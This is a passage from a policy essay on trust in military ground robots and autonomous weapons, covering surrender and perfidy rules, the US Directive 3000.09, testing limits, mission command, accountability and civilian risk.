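Article 41 protects people whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. Remote operation can make recognition harder. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that jamming, weather or terrain can interrupt the control link. If the picture freezes, the operator may never see a soldier's white flag. A robot that stops when it loses contact gives the soldier another chance to surrender, unlike one that continues to its target by itself.

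Critics of autonomous weapons argue that software cannot recognise the subtle cues that distinguish a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting (*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, 2025). A wounded man who can raise only one arm might give such a subtle cue, unlike a soldier with a cardboard sign.

Article 37 of the protocol prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading them to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who come to collect you, and inviting a soldier to follow a drone to safety in order to kill him on the way.

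Ordinary tricks, such as camouflage and decoys, are lawful. Ukrainian forces also used "Trojan" armoured carriers packed with explosives in the operation that Kyiv says led to the 250 captures. Hiding explosives in a military vehicle is not perfidy in itself, but marking the vehicle with a red cross and using it to kill enemy soldiers would be. Using a fake rescue robot to attack civilians would be a war crime whatever its markings, because the law forbids all deliberate attacks on civilians.

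Article 37 does not clearly cover a soldier who pretends to surrender and then destroys an empty robot, because he has not killed, injured or captured anyone. The protocol separately forbids misusing a flag of truce, so he could still break the law by waving a white flag. Even if his trick was lawful, it would make operators more suspicious of soldiers who later tried to surrender.

An operator can give that next soldier the benefit of the doubt, because waiting to see whether a surrender is genuine risks only a machine. Infantry in the same position might have to risk their lives. But this advantage lasts only until people have to approach and search the prisoner. A betrayal by the operator would be harder to undo. Soldiers who had seen a drone lead a comrade to his death would have good reason to keep fighting, even if every later offer was sincere.

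## Who must ensure that a robot deserves trust?

Civilians and enemy soldiers cannot test a robot before deciding whether to approach it, and most soldiers cannot test one properly either. Their trust can be calibrated only if someone finds out what the robot can do and the people who depend on it hear the result. For example, trainers who vouch for a mine detector that nobody has tested in the rain are guessing that it works in those conditions, and even if it has been tested, the results do not help drivers who never hear them.

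Several groups share the work of ensuring that a robot deserves trust. Developers know the software best, but they also want to sell it. Test agencies are more independent but may have little time with the robot. Commanders decide where to use it, and governments write the rules and pay for the tests. The evidence here is mostly rules, official letters and expert argument, so it shows who is supposed to do what, but not whether soldiers' trust became more accurate as a result.

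### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

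The directive covers both kinds of weapon but excludes unarmed vehicles, such as robots that carry supplies, look for mines or evacuate the wounded. An American unit that used robots mostly for deliveries and evacuations, as Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade does, would therefore do most of its robot work under other safety rules.

For armed robots, the directive divides the work among several parts of the Pentagon:

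| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Army, Navy, Air Force and special operations command | Test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and certify its operators' training |
| Operational test office | Set standards for testing and for collecting data after the weapon enters service |
| Senior officials | Approve or refuse certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use |
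| Regional and other combatant commanders | Use the weapon only in ways consistent with its testing, training and approval |

These duties apply to the Pentagon's own organisations. A manufacturer's obligations come mainly from its contract, so an official who wants to know about a robot's failures in the factory has to include a term requiring the manufacturer to report them.

The directive also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform. The controls must show the weapon's status and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off. Operators and commanders must receive the kind of training the Patriot crews of 2003 needed, which teaches the weapon's limits, including how it behaves when an enemy interferes.

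However, the directive does not require anyone to check whether operators' expectations match the test results. A certified operator could know every control and still expect the weapon to perform far better in rain than it does. Comparing operators' predictions of the weapon's performance with the test data would reveal this.

The best-known provision requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The analyst Paul Scharre (2023) noted that the Pentagon had kept this wording from 2012 and that it was central to the US position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous. One practical argument for flexible wording is that a crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot deliberate as long as a crew that has watched a building all day. But without a definition of "appropriate levels",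 testers will find it hard to fail a weapon for allowing too little human judgment.

Some weapons do not need the senior officials' approval. A ground robot could shoot down attacking drones to protect itself, under an operator's supervision, without this review, but a robot that selected soldiers to shoot at would need it. Supervised defence of bases against missile attack is also exempt, which seems to cover systems like Patriot. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review. Exempt weapons still need testing, but senior officials do not have to confirm that it was done.

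The reviews can do little for outsiders' trust if the Pentagon does not discuss them. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon stayed quiet about how it was carrying them out, despite the publication's repeated questions. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a list of weaknesses. But an allied commander who hears only that a weapon has "passed review" does not know under which conditions it passed.

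### Pressure to change the rules

The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the Pentagon may have replaced the provisions described above.

Annual reviews could improve the rules, since the software changes quickly. But Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) pointed out that the memorandum also aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also said an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace.

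A Senate committee proposed writing more detailed rules into law that same month. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to let operators intervene, switch to manual control and see adequate monitoring data. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. These requirements are easier to test than "appropriate" judgement, because an evaluator can press the stop button and check whether the weapon stops. The draft would give the operational test office an important role, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds.

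The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could greatly help soldiers calibrate their trust, because serious errors may be too rare for any one unit to learn from. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 missions, and each of 100 units runs 500 missions a year. A single unit would see one such mistake every ten years on average, while the central record would gain ten a year. The record would help soldiers only if someone turned its entries into warnings and sent them to the units.

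The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons help determine which weapons senior officials must review, and they may change too. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of starting again.

Responsibility within the Pentagon is also shifting. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were working to set up a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Senate committee had separately recommended a robotics command responsible for joint training, doctrine and operational use. Combining these jobs could bring lessons from the field to trainers faster. But a command that exists to use robots will want them to look successful, so someone outside it should judge the tests.

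### Why a good test result may not last

Even a long test leaves some uncertainty. A robot that fails seriously once in 100 runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a serious failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that a robot fails seriously less than once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a serious failure. If the software changes every month, they may not have time to repeat those runs after each change.

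The calculation also holds only if conditions at the front resemble those on the test range. Suppose all 300 test runs had a good radio link, but at the front the enemy jams the link on 30% of runs and the robot fails in a fifth of those. Jamming alone would then cause failures on 6% of runs, although the test suggested a rate below 1%.

Some surroundings are hard to anticipate even without an enemy. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulations but dealt poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by crossing away from a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle. Software has improved greatly since then, but a checkpoint robot may still meet people its testers did not anticipate, such as a farmer carrying a long metal pipe or a family pushing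 a cart at night.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the robot fails. An opponent who discovers that a certain decoy fools the robot will use it more often, so the robot's error rate in the field can rise even if its software and the terrain stay the same. The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries, but testers can include only the tricks they know or can imagine.

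The directive requires new tests after software changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work. If a change creates a new operating mode, testers may also have to examine how the robot moves between modes. For example, an update might make an armed robot return home when it loses contact. Testing only the return journey would miss a fault that leaves the gun active if contact fails while the robot is firing.

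Mayer notes that armies may be able to update whole swarms of robots with a few keystrokes. This helps when the update fixes a fault, but a bad update could put the same fault in every robot. If one robot fails and a commander sends a second, it may then fail for the same reason, making it a much weaker backup than an independent machine would be.

The directive requires monitoring for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. If the environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon may also need a new senior review. Crews would benefit from a shorter version of the same information. A card might tell them that version 6 of the software identified vehicles correctly in 96% of daylight trials, that nobody has tested it in snow, and that they should stop using automatic targeting if the picture freezes.

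### Studying the people as well as the machines

Konaev and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines. Defence researchers tended instead to "build trust into the system" through features such as reliability and explainability.

They thought this engineering was necessary but not enough. In one of their examples, a soldier driving a truck in a convoy with driverless trucks needs to know what one of them will do if it meets an obstacle. Engineers can build a system that answers this question in plain language, but only a study of drivers can show whether they will ask it, understand the answer and act on it under fire.

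Military researchers have since done some of this work. They have questioned the crews at Fort Carson, tested a trust questionnaire on soldiers who used AI weapons, and measured how often West Point cadets followed bad advice. These are only a few studies, so someone would have to survey the Pentagon's research programmes again to learn whether the overall balance has shifted. The gap CSET described also remains in practice, since the Army's questionnaire still did not clearly measure trust in 2025.

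Konaev and colleagues also recommended research with allied countries. They warned that joint operations could suffer if commanders in some NATO countries are more reluctant than others to use AI. Giving all the allies the same test results would help, but they might still disagree about how much risk to accept.

### Commanding a robot instead of controlling it

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real control over the use of force. The term has no agreed definition, and a United Nations expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues proposed "meaningful human command" as a better model for armies. They argue that the idea of "control" is based on robots with little autonomy and operators who manage every detail, and will become too restrictive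 as robots do more by themselves.

Their alternative borrows from mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. An officer might tell a supply robot to deliver ammunition before dark, stay away from a school and turn back if its chance of arriving falls below 60%. The robot would choose the route. An operator exercising close control would have to approve each turn, which becomes impossible when the enemy jams the link to the robot.

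The proposal draws on Australian military doctrine. In that doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and must make sure that everyone in the organisation understands the problem they have to solve. Trust between commanders and subordinates depends on competence at the assigned task. Unlike the American directive, which sets out tests, reviews and training for particular weapons, the Australian doctrine concerns command in general and was written for people. It makes clear who is accountable for an operation, but gives no procedure for finding out whether a robot is competent.

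Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet some of the principles of mission command only in certain contexts. A human subordinate told to "stay away from the school" will probably also avoid a playground across the road, but a robot might treat the school's outer wall as the limit. To trust the robot the right amount, the commander has to know how it will interpret new orders, which is harder to test than whether it can follow a route. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional scenario, so they have not yet shown that commanders can do this.

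### Can soldiers trust a weapon as they trust one another?

In 2018, Heather Roff and David Danks doubted that soldiers could trust autonomous weapons, at least under current practices. They distinguished trust based on predictability, which suits ordinary tools, from a deeper trust based on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. They argued that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough for the first kind in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need the second kind, but they cannot develop it under the way armies now buy weapons and train with them.

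One reply is to narrow the weapon's task. A robot that may fire only at armoured vehicles, in one valley and for one hour, is easier to predict than one ordered to defend a district. The directive's limits on time and area serve this purpose. Soldiers can also rely on people they hardly know, such as a pilot from another country, because they trust the institution that trained them. They could rely on a robot similarly if its testing were good enough.

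These replies work for narrow tasks, but much less well for mission command, which depends on subordinates using their judgement when the plan fails. Better average reliability would therefore not solve the problem Roff and Danks raise for "meaningful human command". Until a commander has good evidence of how a robot will interpret an unfamiliar situation, it is safer to give it narrower orders.

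### Should robots be responsive instead?

Erin Chiou and John Lee argued in 2021 that calibration is too limited a goal, although Lee had helped to establish it as co-author of the 2004 review. They wanted designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which people can influence the machine and it responds to them.

Suppose a supply robot is approaching smoke. A driver with well-calibrated trust might know that the robot gets through smoke only half the time, and take another road. If the robot is responsive, the driver can instead warn it about a ditch hidden by the smoke, and it can slow down and steer around the ditch. A researcher who only compared the driver's trust with the robot's past reliability might overlook this better option.

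Responsiveness can make a robot more trustworthy, but the driver still has to judge how well it responds and calibrate their trust to match. The robot may acknowledge a warning about a ditch and drive into it anyway, or respond just as readily to a false warning from an enemy who has broken into the link. Jamming also limits responsiveness, because the robot cannot respond to warnings it does not receive.

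### Who takes the blame when trust is misplaced?

Some critics object to talk of trusting machines. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that nobody should need to trust AI, because the people who make and use it should be accountable for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. For example, an inquiry could blame a soldier for "operator over-trust" when the soldier's instructors had said to trust the robot.

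People can misuse the word "trust" in the way the objection describes, but that is not a reason to stop studying trust. Knowing why an operator relied on a robot can reveal that someone else misled the operator. The directive's definition of a failure includes faulty interaction between people and machines, so a confusing display can count as a failure of the system.

An investigator can ask where the necessary information stopped. Suppose an armed robot fires on a friendly truck after an update:

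| What the investigator finds | Who bears most of the responsibility |
|---|---|
| The developer knew the update caused such errors and hid them | The developer |
| Nobody tested the update | The officials who allowed its use |
| Testers found the fault, but the unit never heard | Whoever failed to pass on the warning |
| The commander knew and sent the robot among friendly trucks | The commander |
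| The operator knew, had time to stop it and did nothing | The operator |

Several of these could be true at once, and blaming one person should not excuse the others. Good records would make the investigation easier, which is another argument for the Senate committee's proposals. The investigator's independence matters too. In an assessment of the 2026 memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Commanders who ordered a robot into service quickly may then help decide whether haste caused the accident.

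### What civilians are owed

Soldiers can receive training and test results, but civilians near an armed robot usually get neither, and nobody asks whether they accept the risk. The directive requires officials to verify, before formal development begins, that a weapon's design and intended use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Gallego asked the Pentagon what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the group responsible for autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to preventing harm to them.

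Counting total deaths can hide a transfer of risk to civilians. Suppose that over a year, soldiers guarding a checkpoint would suffer three deaths and mistakenly kill one civilian. A robot in their place would put no soldiers at risk but would mistakenly kill three civilians. Total deaths would fall from four to three, while civilian deaths would triple.

An army might reply that civilians do not consent to the risk from human soldiers either, and that many soldiers are conscripts who did not choose to be there. The law of war also permits some risk to civilians. Even so, a reasonable minimum would be that a robot should endanger civilians no more than the soldiers it replaces. This would sometimes require an army to give up a robot that could save its own soldiers. But those soldiers have weapons, training and commanders responsible for them, while civilians queuing at a checkpoint may have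 no other road home. The rule might also favour robots in some places, because an operator out of danger can wait before firing.

Civilians also need some information, though much less than an operator does. People who live near a checkpoint with a robot should know who runs the robot, what it will do if they approach, how to reach a person and how to report harm. An army can tell them this without revealing which decoys fool the robot's sensors. Independent inspectors could examine the secret test results on civilians' behalf and publish whether the robot met the standard for civilian safety. If the robot injures someone, the army should investigate and compensate them even if no operator was at fault, because they never had a chance to judge whether the robot deserved trust.
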